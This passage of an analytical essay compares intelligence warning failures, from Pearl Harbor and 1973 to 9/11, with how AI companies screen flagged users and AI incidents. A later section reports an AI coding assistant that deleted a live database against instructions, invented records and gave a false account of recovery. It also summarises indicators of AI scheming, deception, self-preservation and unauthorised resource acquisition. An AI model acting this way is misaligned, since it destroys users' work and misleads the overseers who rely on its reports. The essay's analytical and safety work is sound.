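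David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, disagreed with Wohlstetter. In *The Intelligence Failure of Pearl Harbor* (Foreign Affairs, 1991), he argued that the failure lay in collecting intelligence rather than in analyzing it, because not one intercepted message revealed a plan to attack Pearl Harbor. If so, better analysis would not have saved the fleet. Japan's planners had told very few people, and even their own ambassadors in Washington did not know. American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages, but the National WWII Museum notes that the Japanese army and navy used different codes, which the Americans had only partly broken. The carriers also crossed the Pacific in radio silence.

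Kahn seems to be right on the narrow point. The request for a grid of the harbour comes closest to a counterexample, but it was compatible with sabotage, a submarine attack or plain curiosity. The one explicit warning came in January 1941, when Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, reported a story from the Peruvian minister there that Japan planned a surprise mass attack on Pearl Harbor if trouble broke out with the United States. But this was diplomatic gossip rather than an intercept, and naval intelligence told Kimmel that it did not believe the story when it passed it on.

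However, officers could work out the danger without any intercept. In March 1941 General Frederick Martin and Admiral Patrick Bellinger, who were responsible for the air defence of Hawaii, wrote that a fast Japanese raiding force might arrive with no prior warning from intelligence. Their official paper described the attack rather well months beforehand, but it gave no date, and nobody could keep a fleet permanently at sea just because an attack was possible. The Ward and the Opana operators gave much more specific warnings, but with an hour or less to act on them.

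The disagreement affects what a company should fix. If Wohlstetter is right, the evidence is in the records and staff need better ways of picking it out. But if the records do not contain it, as Kahn argues, re-sorting them will mostly produce more false alarms.

### The arithmetic of rare danger

How hard it is to pick out a true warning depends on numbers, and a hypothetical example shows this better than Pearl Harbor can. Its figures are all made up and don't describe any actual company.

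Suppose a chatbot has 100 million accounts, and 100 of them belong to people who are planning to hurt somebody. The company's software flags 90% of those 100 accounts and 0.1% of all the others. Reviewers read every flagged account. They keep 80% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones, and dismiss the rest.

| Stage | Dangerous accounts | Harmless accounts | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|
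| All accounts | 100 | 99,999,900 | 1 in 1 million |
| After the software | 90 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| After the reviewers | 72 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 15, or 6.7% |

This is a good system by most standards. The software clears 99.9% of harmless people, and the reviewers correctly dismiss 99 of every 100 harmless cases they see. Yet about fourteen of every fifteen people left at the end are harmless. The company has also missed 28 of the 100 dangerous people, because the software failed to flag ten and the reviewers dismissed eighteen.

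Odds make it easier to see why. The odds that an account is dangerous start at about 1 to 1 million. The software is 900 times as likely to flag a dangerous account as a harmless one (90% divided by 0.1%), so a flag multiplies the odds by 900. A reviewer is 80 times as likely to keep a dangerous account as a harmless one (80% divided by 1%), so keeping it multiplies the odds by another 80. Together these steps provide very strong evidence, multiplying the odds by 72,000. But dangerous accounts are so rare that the odds are still only about 7 to 100.

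The calculation also shows that reducing false flags makes each remaining flag far more believable than catching more dangerous accounts does. If the software caught 99 of the dangerous accounts instead of 90, seven more dangerous people would reach the next stage, but the dangerous share of the accounts left after review would rise only from 6.7% to about 7.3%. If the software instead wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless accounts rather than 0.1%, that share would rise to roughly 42%.

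The example is too favorable because it assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently of the software. Both may well mistake a first-person short story about a school shooting for a real threat, and a person who disguises a plan as a story may get past both. In such cases a human reading adds much less than a factor of 80.

The example also treats each person as either dangerous or harmless, but people waver. Someone who is angry and half-serious in June may have forgotten the whole thing by July, or may have bought a gun. This makes the true base rate hard to define, let alone measure.

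### What the queue does to the person reading it

A reviewer in this example who reads 100 flagged accounts a day will see a dangerous one, on average, about once every eleven working days, and will seldom find out which it was. Someone who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

This probably affects how people read. Kimmel's wait for confirmation of the submarine report is one example, and psychologists have produced the effect in the laboratory. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for particular objects, in a rough imitation of airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The targets were no harder to see, but people who had found nothing in image after image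 gave up sooner.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff questioned what kind of error this was. They let volunteers correct their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. At least in this experiment, people had often noticed the target just after entering the usual answer. If reviewers make the same mistake, an easy way to reopen a case they have just closed would recover some of the missed warnings. It would not help a reviewer who had read the whole conversation and misjudged it.

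Hospitals have a related problem called alarm fatigue. Staff who hear constant false alarms respond more slowly or switch the alarms off. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, warned in 2013 that between 85% and 99% of alarm signals from medical devices needed no clinical intervention. Over three and a half years it had received 98 reports of alarm-related incidents, and the patient died in 80 of them. The reports were voluntary and came from cases that had gone wrong, so they show that alarm fatigue can kill but give little idea of how often it does.

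None of these people were reading conversations. Reviewers ought to be more attentive than nurses, because reading flags is a reviewer's whole job, while a nurse hears alarms while doing something else. But true cases were at least ten times as common in the baggage experiment as they are in the invented queue, and a threat in a long conversation is less distinct than an object in a picture. The safest inference is that a reviewer's accuracy depends partly on what else is in the queue.

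This can make more sensitive software, with the longer queue it brings, a bad bargain. Suppose the company in the example loosened its software until it caught 95 of the dangerous accounts, at the price of wrongly flagging 0.3% of the others. Reviewers would now face about 300,000 flags instead of 100,000. If the extra load and the thinner mixture lowered the share of dangerous accounts they kept from 80% to 70%, about 66 dangerous people would reach the next stage, six fewer than before. The software would have improved on paper and the company would have become worse at its job. (The drop to 70% is also invented, and the company could avoid it by hiring more reviewers, though they would see the same thin mixture.)

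Little is public about the workload of OpenAI's reviewers. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes "a small team" that reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and that can ban accounts. In introducing its story about these reviewers, the Pulitzer Center reports that the group of one woman, whom it calls Sarah, had to search through millions of messages. That doesn't establish how many flags one person handled in a day, or how many of those flags turned out to matter. But the laboratory results suggest that a few people reviewing so many messages would miss some real warnings.

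A team's instructions also determine what it treats as noise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times story that Khaleej Times republished, reports that OpenAI's investigators had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and it did not see how often disturbing conversations occurred. This fits Schelling's phrase about familiar dangers. An investigator who looks for organised fraud can work conscientiously and still have no reason to stop at a lonely person who has begun to believe that the chatbot is a spirit.

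### When a small chance is worth a warning

A reviewer who thinks "this is probably nothing" is nearly always right, but can't decide what to do from that alone. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) presents a mathematical model of an intelligence analyst who must decide each day whether to warn a commander or wait for more evidence, and applies the model to the ten days before Pearl Harbor.

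Their analyst first assigns probabilities to where the Japanese carriers might be going. A July 1941 Army study had listed five places that Japan might try to occupy, and Hawaii was not among them. Other reports cautioned that Japan might act "unpredictably", so Blum and Paté-Cornell added Oahu to the list. After accounting for the breakdown in negotiations and a report that Japanese task forces were forming, the model gives a probability of 85.5% for Manila Bay in the Philippines and 9.5% for Oahu.

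Next, the model estimates where the carriers are. It divides the Pacific into large triangles and works out, for every twelve hours, how likely the carriers are to be in each. The only evidence is radio silence. American listening stations had last attributed a signal to the carriers on 26 November, and the Office of Naval Intelligence concluded that they were still in home waters. This was reasonable, since ships in port have little need of long-range radio, but ships secretly crossing an empty ocean are silent too. The model puts the probability of another half-day of silence at 80% if the carriers are in home waters or on the open Pacific, 50% if they are near a target, and 20% if they are near China or Japan's island bases to the south, where American analysts expected a lot of radio traffic. As the silence continues, Oahu gradually becomes a more probable target and an early strike on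 Manila becomes less likely.

In the model, an attack on Oahu never becomes likely. The probability is about 0.5% on 5 December for an attack within four days, and 2.5% on 6 December for an attack within a week. Yet the recommended date for an Oahu warning is 2 December, when the probability is too small to see on the graph. This is because Blum and Paté-Cornell treat an alert as one hundred-thousandth as bad as a successful surprise attack on Oahu. Leaving aside the value of waiting for better evidence, an alert is therefore worth issuing whenever its chance of preventing such an attack is better than 1 in 100,000. Waiting has some value in the model because commanders prefer not to commit early, so the analyst holds off until further delay would leave the fleet less than the two days it needs to prepare.

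A person who asks only which explanation is most likely will never act on a rare danger, because the innocent explanation is always more likely. They also have to ask what happens if the innocent explanation is wrong. On this view, the 6.7% in the invented queue could be very high or low, depending on what the company proposes to do to the other 93.3%. The later section on thresholds covers this.

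The date of 2 December deserves much less trust. Blum and Paté-Cornell found no document in which the commanders weighed the harm of a false alert against the harm of an attack, so they chose the figures from their own sense of history, and they report that the result is sensitive to the figure for a missed attack. They were also writing in 2018, when the outcome of the attack was well known. They say that the model will never show an analyst that the starting probabilities are wrong, and it can't warn of a crisis that nobody has thought to include.

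Two other assumptions limit what an AI company could take from the model. It assumes that war is certain, so an alert can be premature but never false, whereas most people in a reviewer's queue will never attack anyone. The model also assigns every alert the same penalty, whether it is the first or the fiftieth, but earlier alarms change how people treat the next one. In June 1940 the Army feared a raid from across the Pacific and put Hawaii on full alert for weeks, but no raid came. A rule of warning at 1 chance in 100,000 would produce many such alerts, and commanders would soon give them about as little attention as Kimmel's staff gave submarine reports.

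### What a record of disasters leaves out

Almost everything above comes from people who already knew the outcome. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist, tested how this knowledge affects judgement in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave readers a short account of an obscure historical episode, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Readers who were not told the outcome gave a British victory about a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. Readers told an outcome also judged the facts that pointed to it more relevant. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but their answers still shifted towards it.

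People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various events, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. Later studies have mostly confirmed this hindsight bias, though the average effect is modest. The bias matters a great deal in an inquiry, where everybody knows the outcome and witnesses are trying to recall how worried they were.

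An investigator can reduce the problem by mixing the old file with files on people who hurt nobody, then giving them all to reviewers who don't know how any of the cases ended. That requires keeping those other files, and inquiries into disasters seldom collect them.

The lack of such files would be a problem even without hindsight bias. In the invented example, the reviewers dismissed eighteen dangerous people and about 99,000 harmless ones. If all eighteen went on to attack somebody, about one dismissal in 5,500 would have preceded an attack. A commission investigating the attacks would find a dismissed flag in every case, and would be tempted to conclude that dismissing such flags is reckless. To learn whether the eighteen files looked different from the rest, it would have to read a sample of the others. If they looked the same, better judgement by the reviewers would not have saved anyone.

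Erik Dahl, a political scientist and former naval intelligence officer, tried to fill this gap by studying successes alongside failures. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), he compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers discovered a Japanese plan in time for the Navy to ambush the attackers. He also compared the 1998 bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania with a 1993 plot to blow up landmarks in New York, which the FBI stopped with the help of an informant among the plotters. He found that officials often had plenty of general warning before the failures, but it did them little good. The successes came when they had precise information about a particular attack and leaders were willing to listen to it. Dahl's view of Pearl Harbor is therefore much closer to Kahn's than to Wohlstetter's.

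Dahl's *The Plots That Failed* (2011) examined 176 unsuccessful terrorist plots against American targets and found that ordinary police work, informants and tips from the public had stopped more of them than clever analysis of scattered clues. This is evidence against the idea that the answer is always in the files and only needs someone clever enough to piece it together.

Dahl's comparison also has weaknesses. Some of the foiled plots would probably have collapsed on their own, and in others an informant kept the plan going, so foiling a plot did not always prevent a disaster. It is also hard to judge how willing a leader was to listen without relying on whether the leader acted. Finally, the comparison omits the largest group, the warnings that had no attack behind them. Dahl can therefore show that precise warnings tend to precede successful prevention, but not how many precise-sounding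 warnings were false.

Still, Midway suggests testing an uncertain warning, which neither more sensitive software nor a sterner attitude to risk would do. In the spring of 1942 American codebreakers knew that Japan was preparing to attack a place it called "AF", but were not sure where it was. Commander Joseph Rochefort's unit in Hawaii, which had lost track of the Japanese carriers before Pearl Harbor, suspected Midway. The Navy had the base there report over unencrypted radio that its fresh-water plant had broken down. Within days the Americans intercepted a Japanese message that AF was short of water.

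With that test, which took only a short radio message, the Navy turned an ambiguous warning into a specific one. A reviewer with a vague but worrying conversation can try something similar by searching the user's other conversations for a named target, a date or a weapon. But the Navy deceived only the enemy at Midway, whereas the reviewer is reading a user's private conversations, and in the invented queue about 1,100 such users are harmless for every one who is not.

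## How a shared belief explains warnings away

At Midway the Navy set up a test that could have proved its codebreakers wrong. An organisation that is already sure of the answer is less likely to run such a test. It usually has good reasons for its belief about what an enemy, a user or a computer system will do. When a report does not fit that belief, somebody finds a plausible, innocent explanation, so the belief stays as strong as before. Somebody then explains the next report separately, and nobody has to ask how likely it is that all the explanations are right.

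### Israel's "conception" in 1973

On 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked the Israeli forces holding Sinai and the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967. Brookings' *Enigma* puts the Israeli dead at 2,656. About 80% of Israel's army were reservists, so its defence plans needed at least two days' warning. Military intelligence had promised in writing in 1972 that five or six days' warning was much more likely, but it gave nine and a half hours.

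The Agranat Commission (1974) blamed this largely on what Israelis called "the conception". Intelligence officers believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and cripple its airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt.

The belief came from an excellent source, Ashraf Marwan, who was the son-in-law of Egypt's late president Nasser and a spy for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. He reported that President Anwar Sadat would not fight until he had long-range bombers and Scud missiles. This was true until late 1972, when Sadat settled for a smaller war. His army would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of Sinai under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles to force negotiations. According to Brookings, Marwan reported this change too, some time after April 1973.

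The Soviet Union also delivered Scuds that summer. *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* (Oren, 2023) describes Israeli analysts arguing over whether the missiles had arrived and who controlled them, and deciding that Egypt's army probably could not use them yet. The delivery met part of the condition for abandoning the conception, but the analysts found a reason not to count it.

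In the two weeks before the war, Israeli officials received a series of warnings and explained nearly all of them:

| Date | Report | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | King Hussein of Jordan secretly tells Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syria's army is in position to attack and that he thinks Egypt will cooperate | Too vague, and probably guesswork |
| 30 September | The CIA passes on a report that five Syrian divisions are ready to attack | Alarmist |
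| From 1 October | Egypt calls up reserves, cancels leave and moves ammunition to the canal | An exercise, like earlier ones |
| 3 October | Syria has 850 tanks near the front, against 250 in May | Syria fears an Israeli attack, having lost 13 aircraft in an air battle in September |
| 5 October | Soviet aircraft fly out the families of Soviet diplomats and advisers | None that satisfied anyone, but the estimate stays at "low probability" |

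Each explanation was reasonable. Egypt had announced its exercise in the press, and hardly any of its own soldiers knew it was a cover. Of eighteen Egyptian colonels Israel later captured, only four had known on 4 October that war was coming.

### What happens when nobody adds up the reports

A hypothetical example shows what analysts lose by weighing such reports in isolation. Suppose they start with a 1% chance of war, and each of the five reports is three times as likely to appear if war is coming as if it is not. An analyst who weighs each report against the original 1% never gets above 3%. An analyst who updates the estimate after each report multiplies the odds by three five times, or by 243 in all, and ends at about 71%.

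This overstates the case, because the CIA's report also came from King Hussein. Counting the two reports from him as one leaves four and lowers the probability to about 45%. Other connections between the reports could lower it further. Still, a general who hears "45%" will probably call up some reservists, which he may not do if he hears "3%" five times.

The belief was also less widely shared than it appeared to those at the top. Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov followed the Egyptian army for the intelligence staff of Israel's Southern Command. On 1 and 3 October, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, he gave his superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, documents indicating that Egypt was preparing for war. Siman-Tov thought the exercise might be camouflage, but Gedalia accepted the conception and did not circulate the documents. Lieutenant Colonel Zusia Keniezer,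 the analyst responsible for Jordan, had listened in on King Hussein's meeting and told General Aryeh Shalev, the head of research, that war was coming. Shalev called him an "alarmist". Another officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack, as Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*.

Later research suggests that five of the six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria in military intelligence thought by 5 October that war was certain or highly likely. Israel's leaders received a single estimate and didn't know what these analysts thought. American agreement with that estimate wasn't a second opinion either. James Schlesinger, then US defence secretary, later recalled that "the U.S. mind set was the Israelis know best."

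General Eli Ze'ira, the director of military intelligence, did have something like the Midway test. Israel had planted secret listening devices in Egypt, and he regarded them as insurance in case the analysts were wrong. But using them risked losing them, and because he thought war unlikely, he refused to switch them on until shortly before it began, and then only for a few hours. He also refused on 1 October to call up extra analysts. His confidence in the belief therefore made him less likely to discover that it was wrong.

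### The alert of May 1973

Ze'ira had been right five months earlier. In April, Marwan warned that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Military intelligence called this very unlikely, but General David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, ordered a partial mobilisation, and no attack came. *Surprise Attack* (Chorev, 1996) records that critics called the mobilisation costly and unnecessary, and that the episode strengthened decision-makers' belief in the conception.

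By October, the events of May had become an argument against new warnings. On 3 October Shalev reminded the prime minister that his branch had been right in May. The Jerusalem Post's *Declassified Yom Kippur War papers reveal new insights into '73 intel units* reports that Yona Bendman, who ran the Egyptian desk, gave May's similar build-up as one reason his staff did not take the new one seriously. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph, whom Chorev cites, thinks Ze'ira had become more concerned with avoiding another expensive alert than with giving warning.

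They read too much into one success, since anyone who predicts on a given day that there will be no war is nearly always right. Much of Egypt's artillery and bridging equipment had also stayed near the canal after the May exercise, so its presence there in the autumn was not new.

It is also hard to judge whether an alert was correct, because mobilising can put off the expected attack. Oren points out that if Israel had mobilised in time in October, Sadat could have called off the war, ridiculed the Israelis as prone to panic, and tried again later. A correct warning would then have been recorded as a false alarm. The May alert probably was a false alarm, since Chorev writes that the crisis was not part of Sadat's plan, but Israeli officials could not have been sure of this in the summer of 1973.

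### What the Agranat Commission found

The commission gave three reasons for the failure. Intelligence officers had clung to the conception after it was obsolete. Ze'ira had promised the army a timely warning without grounds for doing so. And his staff had misjudged the many warnings of the last few days because they could explain them all as signs of an exercise in Egypt and a defensive deployment in Syria. The commission recommended removing Ze'ira, Shalev and Elazar from their posts. It found that the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had not been obliged to order more than his generals advised.

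It also found that Elazar should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of that week, and an extensive one by the morning of 5 October, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. On this view, the forces on Israel's borders were reason enough to prepare, whatever anyone believed about Sadat's plans. This approach doesn't depend on the conception at all, but Chorev asks how a country that always responds to what its enemies could do can ever keep its forces below their maximum.

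Oren thinks the commission blamed the wrong belief. In his account, Dayan, Elazar and Meir had stopped relying on the "low probability" estimate about 36 hours before the war and were acting on the suspicion that war might come. They still didn't call up the reserves, because they believed the regular army could stop any attack alone. He also thinks the commission blamed generals and intelligence chiefs and spared the politicians, who hadn't thought it urgent to give up territory in negotiations.

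He is probably right that this second belief mattered. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model implies that leaders who expect to win easily even when surprised can ignore a fairly large chance of war. But the two beliefs were connected. The Agranat Commission found that the army had relied on Ze'ira's promise of warning, and so had no properly detailed plan for the regulars to hold both fronts alone. Nobody had worked through what would happen if both beliefs were wrong.

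The commission wanted several agencies to assess intelligence, so that no single view could go unchallenged. Military intelligence also set up a devil's advocate unit, which a later section examines. These changes had mixed results. When Sadat flew to Jerusalem in 1977 to make peace, military intelligence still thought the visit might be a trick. Brookings recounts that before Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, its leaders and intelligence services came to believe that Lebanon's Christian militias would be reliable allies. In the Brookings account, military intelligence was reluctant to challenge Mossad about this new shared belief.

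### Jericho Wall

Hamas, the armed Islamist group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur attack. It killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

Israeli intelligence obtained Hamas's plan more than a year before the attack, Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in The New York Times (*Israel Knew Hamas's Attack Plan More Than a Year Ago*, 2023). The roughly forty-page document, which the Israelis code-named "Jericho Wall", called for a barrage of rockets, drones to knock out the cameras and automated guns along the border, and gunmen who would cross on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider. Hamas followed it closely. The officers who had read the plan thought it described what Hamas would like to do, but that Hamas couldn't carry out an attack on that scale.

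In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, reported that Hamas had held a day-long exercise that matched the plan. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza praised her analysis but called the scenario "totally imaginative" and wrote, "In short, let's wait patiently." The analyst replied that this was a plan to start a war, not just to raid a village, and reminded her colleagues of what had happened in 1973. The colonel did not dispute what she had seen, but as with Egypt's exercise, they disagreed about what it meant.

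The soldiers who watched the Gaza border through cameras, most of them young women, had noticed changes too. Survivors and relatives told Israeli journalists that the observers had reported men rehearsing attacks on mock-ups and strangers studying the fence, and that officers had dismissed the reports. They gave these accounts after the attack, so hindsight may have affected them. The analyst's emails are better evidence because she wrote them in July.

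The Israeli military's own inquiries, published in February 2025, found that it had believed for years that Hamas did not want a large war and that Israel was deterring Hamas. Planners assumed that Hamas could invade at no more than eight points along the border, but it had prepared more than sixty routes. The night before the attack, officers learned that Hamas members had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards. They discussed this and other signs but found reassuring explanations, partly because Hamas had activated such cards before and nothing had followed.

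In November 2025 a panel of former senior officers led by Sami Turgeman judged several of these inquiries inadequate, and the army ordered a new investigation of how it had handled Jericho Wall. By the end of that year the government had not appointed an independent state commission like the Agranat Commission. The main findings therefore come from the army's investigations of itself and do not cover the ministers who set Israel's policy towards Hamas. They also do not show how many other plans and exercises officers had rightly dismissed, so it is hard to say how much the analyst's warning should have stood out. But few armies can have studied a warning failure as thoroughly as Israel's had studied 1973, and its officers made much the same mistake again, so knowing about the mechanism does not seem to give much protection against it.

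### The same fault in the other direction

The American assessment of Iraq in 2002 is a good reason to doubt that intelligence services should simply worry more. That October, the US intelligence agencies stated in a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint formal judgement, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Inspectors then found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

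This belief also had a reasonable basis. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that the agencies had badly underestimated how close Iraq was to a nuclear bomb, and Iraq spent years obstructing the inspectors. By 2002, analysts were treating ambiguous evidence about Iraq as incriminating, much as Israeli analysts had treated ambiguous evidence as harmless. They mistook aluminium tubes that Iraq was buying for parts of machines to enrich uranium. When they found little direct evidence of weapons, many took this as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding them.

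The Senate intelligence committee concluded in 2004 that the agencies suffered from a "collective presumption" that Iraq had an active and growing weapons programme. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that analysts believed activity at suspected chemical weapons sites had increased, but that part of the apparent increase may have come from American satellites photographing the sites more often.

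The State Department's small intelligence bureau dissented, writing that the activities the agencies had detected did not add up to a compelling case for a comprehensive Iraqi effort to build nuclear weapons. It also agreed with experts at the Department of Energy that the tubes were probably not for enriching uranium. The estimate included this dissent, but it did not change the main judgement. The bureau did not dissent about chemical and biological weapons, so even the best-known doubters shared much of the belief.

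The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006) that, given Saddam Hussein's record, it was reasonable to think he probably had weapons of mass destruction. He also argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain without necessarily changing their answer. That seems right, and it applies to 1973 as well. Ze'ira's staff could have kept thinking that an exercise was the most likely explanation and still told the government that the chance of war was rising every day. But advice to be more alarmed, which might have helped Israel in 1973, would have made the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons worse.

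### Beliefs of this kind in AI companies

In an AI company, the equivalent belief might be "people who write violent fiction do not act on it", "this is only a test environment", or "that was a glitch". Each is usually true. Public evidence that these beliefs lead staff to dismiss real warnings is uneven.

The evidence is thinnest for the belief about fiction. If Jesse Van Rootselaar was already presenting her scenarios as fiction in June 2025, some of the employees who read them may have dismissed them for that reason. But nobody has published the arguments of those who opposed a referral, and OpenAI said it didn't make one because it saw no credible and imminent planning.

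There is somewhat more evidence on the belief about test environments. In June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff traced a network scan to a hacking test and let the test continue, though their reasoning is not public. OpenAI was relying on that environment's isolation in roughly the way Israel relied on its regular army. When people trust a barrier, what happens behind it seems less urgent, perhaps even when a hole has opened in the barrier itself.

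Mariami Tkeshelashvili of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, says in the institute's *Q&A* (2026) that some troubling behaviour by AI systems in ordinary use is "often dismissed as 'glitches'". She gives no count or named example to support this, and the interview promotes a method for taking such behaviour more seriously. Her remark is a reason to check whether people dismiss such behaviour, but it does not show how common the habit is.

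The opposite belief, that AI models scheme, can distort judgement too. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025, despite instructions to change nothing. It then produced more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that the deletion could not be undone. The paper concludes that the assistant was deceiving people to stop them from intervening, and showed a rudimentary form of self-preservation. That may be right, but coding assistants also invent data and misstate what is possible when they have nothing to conceal. Somebody who already believes that AI models scheme can find confirmation in almost any error, much as the analysts of 2002 found confirmation of their own belief in aluminium tubes.

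### Writing the indicators down in advance

People cannot easily tell when their own belief has become too fixed, so one remedy is to decide beforehand what would count against it. Cynthia Grabo, who spent decades as a warning analyst for the American government, set out this method in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), which she first wrote as a classified handbook in the 1970s. In quiet times, analysts list the steps, called indicators, that an adversary would probably take before attacking. Evidence that the adversary has taken one of these steps is called an indication. Analysts collect indications over weeks or months and look at the whole pattern, giving more weight to steps that are expensive or unusual. Grabo did not think that counting ticks on the list could produce a warning, so somebody still has to judge what the pattern means.

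Listing warning signs in advance helps because analysts decide what a report would mean before they have any reason to explain it away. An Israeli list from the summer of 1973 might have included a call-up of Egyptian reserves, cancelled leave, ammunition at the canal and the departure of Soviet families. Once any three had appeared, a rule could have required an officer outside the research branch to write a new estimate assuming that Egypt's military exercise was cover for an attack, and the chief of staff to decide that day whether to mobilise.

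But a crude list of warning signs might also have triggered an alert in May, and a second costly mobilisation for nothing would have discredited the list. To distinguish May from October, it would have needed quantities. Syria had 250 tanks and 2 anti-aircraft missile batteries deployed forward during the May scare, and 850 tanks and 31 batteries by early October.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a method of this kind for loss of control, by which they mean an AI system departing so far from its authorised limits that its operators can no longer prevent or reverse the harm. They suggest seven indicators:

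- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals of its own while appearing to comply;
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the system's own operators;
- deception;
- self-preserving behaviour, such as resisting shutdown;
- unauthorised resource acquisition, such as gaining access to networks or permissions it was not given;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system has learned the wrong goal but the difference did not show in training;
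- drift, a gradual loss of good behaviour after release.

The warning level, from 0 to 5, then depends on observed cases. At level 1, such behaviour has appeared only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in ordinary use, and level 3 covers several incidents with a consistent pattern. At level 5, controls have broken down and corrective measures do not work.

The unauthorised resource acquisition indicator is close to what Grabo had in mind, because staff can look for it directly. The proposal's examples include unexpected network connections and unusual requests for permissions. OpenAI's findings of May, June and July 2026 would all have gone under this heading, and a single running list might have put them in front of one person. Scheming is a much less useful entry because it is a conclusion about why a model did something. Two people with different beliefs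 can look at the same log and disagree about whether to mark it, which is the problem the list was meant to solve.

The levels have a similar weakness. The proposal's summary associates level 4 with widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm, but it doesn't specify whether one of these is enough. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues interpret the deleted database and a similar episode in a test of GPT-4 as signs of deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming. On that reading, a single accident with a coding assistant might already reach level 4, although isolated incidents belong at level 2. In their interview with the Institute for Security and Technology, they explain the step from level 3 to level 4 differently, as the point where people may no longer be able to reverse what is happening. A company could defend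 any of these definitions, but it would need to choose one before an incident, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick whichever lets work continue.

The proposal also leaves concrete measures to later papers, and a list may change nothing without them. On 5 October 1973, Israeli military intelligence distributed a 43-paragraph review that listed many Egyptian and Syrian preparations. The agency had put the indications side by side, as Grabo recommends, and still concluded that the probability of war was low. Nobody had to act on the list or give it to someone who did not share the conception.

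An adversary can also learn what is on a list. Egypt knew what Israel would be watching for, so it hid its preparations inside an exercise. Similarly, a user who knows that a chatbot company looks for names and dates can leave them out. A list will also miss any danger that its writers did not think of.

A rule that three indicators force a reassessment is harder to apply to individual users because there are so many of them. Suppose a company applies five indicators to the 100,000 harmless flagged accounts in the previous section's invented example, and each indicator appears in 10% of them by chance. If the indicators are independent, about 860 harmless people will show three or more. There could be many more if the indicators tend to occur together, as weapons, named victims and detailed planning do in crime fiction. Israel had to watch two armies, and an army can't move hundreds of tanks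 to a border by chance. A company running a few dozen tests of its own models is in a fairly similar position, so the rule would add little work there. For users, it would give reviewers hundreds of new cases, nearly all of them innocent.

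## What is lost when a warning passes from one level to the next

A list of indicators is useful only if reports that match it reach somebody who has the list. On 11 September 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda members hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. American officials had been passing each other evidence about al-Qaeda for months beforehand. Two inquiries later traced, almost day by day, who wrote, received and read the documents.

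### The Phoenix memo

On 10 July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote to FBI headquarters and the New York office about an "inordinate number" of people of interest to the FBI who were studying at civil aviation colleges in the state. He suspected that bin Laden was coordinating an effort to send students there. He recommended that headquarters compile a list of such colleges and have field offices contact them. He also recommended that headquarters ask other intelligence agencies for anything that supported his suspicion and seek authority to see applicants' visa records.

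The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005) gives the fullest account of what happened next. Williams called his theory a hunch. He knew of no specific plot, so he marked the memo "routine" and expected to wait at least a couple of months for an answer. He worried that people would learn how to sabotage an aircraft or where to hide a bomb on one, and had not thought of suicide pilots.

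The Phoenix office did not enter the memo into the FBI's computer system until 27 July. Williams had addressed it to eight people, six at headquarters and two in New York. But the software alerted only the person assigned the task, and the others had to search for documents that mentioned them. Three of the eight read the memo before 11 September, and none was a manager.

An analyst in the unit that covered radical fundamentalist groups thought the memo belonged to the Bin Laden unit, and an analyst there agreed to take it. On 7 August, before anyone had done any of the research, the first analyst closed the task in the computer with the note "no action at this time, will reconvene on this issue". She told investigators that the research would take a while and that her unit chief wanted tasks closed promptly.

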